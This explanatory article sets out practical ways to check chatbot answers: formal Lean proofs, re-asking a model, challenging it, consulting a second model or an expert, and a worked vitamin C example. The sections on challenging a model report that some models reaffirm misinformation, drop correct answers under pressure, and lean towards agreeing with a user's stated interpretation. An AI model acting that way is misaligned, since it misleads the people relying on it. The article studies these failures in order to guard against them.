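Nobody had to read the proof, or trust Claude, to learn that it was correct. Lean would have rejected the proof if Claude had made a false step anywhere in its 17 million lines. People do have to trust the part of Lean that checks the steps, but this is a comparatively small program that Claude did not write and that people have used on many other proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. The mathematician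 Michael Rubinstein also used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement it was given, so people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they mean. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, expresses the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another, is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number (−2, −4, ...), then the real part of s is 1/2. A mathematician can compare those lines, and the definition of the zeta function they rely on, with a textbook.

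A flawless proof can fail to establish the intended claim if the statement it proves is slightly different. For example, a version of the Riemann hypothesis limited to zeros below a certain height could be true and much easier to prove, but proving it would not settle the full hypothesis. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian published a proof of such a version in 2021, for heights up to 3 trillion, and presented it as a partial result.

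Lean's conventions can also make a formula mean something its author did not intend. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Reviewers use Lean to list a proof's axioms, the assumptions the proof relies on without proving them, because anyone can prove a theorem by assuming it.

So with a formal proof, people can read a much shorter list of definitions and assumptions instead of checking 17 million lines for errors. The main limitation is that most claims can't be proved this way. Lean can't prove or refute "poetry boosts memory by 27%", for example, because the answer depends on what happened to the participants in a study.

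### Asking the model again

Repeating a question takes little effort and needs no outside source. It helps catch guesses, because they tend to vary. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so at least two were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues measured how well this works on 4,326 short factual questions from the benchmark that Oumi used. Each of four leading models from late 2025 answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if the model judged them consistent and abstained otherwise.

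| Share of all questions | Right: asked once | Right: asked twice | Wrong: asked once | Wrong: asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting each model's net score, which takes off a point for every error, from its accuracy.)

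Asking twice removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had declined to answer about a third of the questions when asked once. It may have been withholding its least reliable guesses, in which case more of its remaining errors would be ones it makes consistently.

The method also withheld right answers to between 3 and 13 of every 100 questions. When GPT-5's two answers agreed, they were still wrong about a quarter of the time (14 out of 56). These questions are unusually hard, so the error rate would be lower in ordinary use.

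Asking the same question again won't catch a mistake the model makes every time. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, and a user who got 2 three times in a row would have felt quite sure of it. Terven and colleagues likewise note that systematic errors can escape detection methods based on agreement.

Asking the same question again works better in a new conversation each time, because a model may repeat an earlier answer that is still in the conversation. Asking for a detail, such as a date, also works better than asking for a yes or no, because two guesses at a date will rarely match by chance, while two yes-or-no guesses will match at least half the time.

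### Asking "Are you sure?"

When a user challenges an answer in the same conversation, the model still has its first answer in context and gets no new evidence, only a hint that the user doubts it. Whether it changes its answer may depend more on how it responds to pressure than on whether the answer was right.

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models in long conversations with repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative prompts. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, from University of Arizona News, reports that some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. DeepSeek-R1 counted as the most persuadable, but mostly because the researchers could not reliably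 interpret its sarcastic answers.

Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. To judge whether asking "Are you sure?" helps, a user also needs to know how often a model abandons a right answer.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. When a user asks whether it is sure, it changes 8 of its 10 wrong answers and 18 of its 90 right ones. Of those 26 changes, 18 replace a right answer with a wrong one. A user who accepted every change would end up with at most 80 right answers instead of 90, even though the model is four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

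Something like this happened in an experiment that Philippe Laban and colleagues published in 2023. When they challenged the answers of ten models on seven tasks, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model became less accurate. Today's models may do better when challenged. Neither experiment can show whether they do, because the newest of the seven models in the Arizona tests, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025.

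The wording of a question can also push a model towards agreement. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (2026) warns that models lean towards agreeing when researchers present their own interpretation and ask for feedback. A researcher who asks "What would explain this result?" will learn more than one who asks "This shows that the drug works, doesn't it?" After a doubtful answer, asking the model for a source or a calculation is more useful than asking for reassurance, because the user can check either one.

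### Asking a second model

A second model with different weaknesses can catch errors that the first one repeats. It is particularly good at exposing guesses about obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. One gave a statistical term, one an investment fund and one a form of group shopping. All three were wrong, but anyone who saw two of the answers would have known not to rely on either.

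Checking one model's answer with another is much less useful when their errors have a common cause. Kalai and colleagues found that Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and all these models receive text as tokens instead of letters. Models from different companies also learn from many of the same web pages, so they can pick up the same popular misconceptions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

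Suppose one model gets 10 of 100 four-option questions wrong, and a second model also gets 5 of those 10 wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 3 of those 5, comparing their answers catches 7 of the first model's 10 errors and misses 3. If the second model were instead wrong on a random 10% of questions and chose its wrong options at random, the comparison would miss only about one error in 30. The overlap between the models' errors therefore makes the check miss about nine times as many errors, though it still catches most of them.

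Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one answer is wrong and that the question needs another kind of check. Agreement is especially weak evidence on popular beliefs and on tasks that all models are poorly suited to. A second model is more useful if it has something the first one lacked, such as web search or the original document. It should also get the question without the first model's answer, so that the answer can't influence it.

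### Asking a qualified person

An expert can notice problems that checking individual claims won't reveal, such as a missing option or a question that makes no sense for a particular patient. Experts are also good at judging whether a source applies. They cost more than any other check here, and they can miss errors their whole field shares or details they would have to look up.

A person's check is most independent when they have their own evidence. For example, a doctor can discover that a photo of a mole was misleading by examining the mole, but not by reading the chatbot's description of it. A busy professional might even ask the same chatbot and repeat its answer, so it is reasonable to ask an expert how they know.

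Expert review can lose much of its benefit if the expert sees the model's answer first. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

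The obvious remedy is to have the expert answer first. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, and the extra step did not slow them down. However, they were less likely to agree with the AI even when it was right, so committing to an answer first can make people too reluctant to change it.

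It makes sense to ask the expert the plain question first, note the reply, and only then show the model's answer and ask what is wrong with it. Where the expert and the model disagree, the expert should give reasons that someone can check, because the expert may be wrong. Several of the physicists who set problems for Chandra and colleagues found errors in their own solutions this way.

### Checking an answer with five claims

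Suppose a woman who has had kidney stones is training for her first 5 km run. She asks a chatbot whether vitamin C will keep her from catching colds. It says yes in a short answer that makes five claims. She chooses a way to check each one.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hemilä and Chalker published a review on vitamin C and colds in 2013 | Search for the review | It exists |
| They found that daily vitamin C roughly halves the risk of colds in people under heavy physical stress | Read the review's summary | It says this |
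| Training for a 5 km run counts as heavy physical stress | See who took part in those trials | Marathon runners, skiers and soldiers in subarctic conditions |
| Two 500 mg tablets a day for 12 weeks comes to 168 tablets | Multiply 2 × 7 × 12 | Correct |
| That dose is safe for someone who has had kidney stones | Ask a doctor or pharmacist, without showing them the answer | Perhaps not |

The first four checks take about ten minutes, and the answer fails on the third claim. The review is real and the chatbot describes it correctly, but a few short runs a week are far less strenuous than a marathon or a military exercise in the cold. The same review found that daily vitamin C did not make colds noticeably less common in the general population. Asking the chatbot again might not have exposed the error, because a model that has once counted a beginner's training as "heavy physical stress" could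 easily do so every time.

She now has little reason to buy the tablets, so she can skip the doctor. If she still wants them because they might shorten her colds by about 8%, the claim about kidney stones matters most. A Swedish study from 2013 found that men who took vitamin C supplements were about twice as likely to develop a kidney stone as men who took none. She could find that study herself, but it included no women, and a doctor who knows what kind of stones she had can better judge whether it applies to her.
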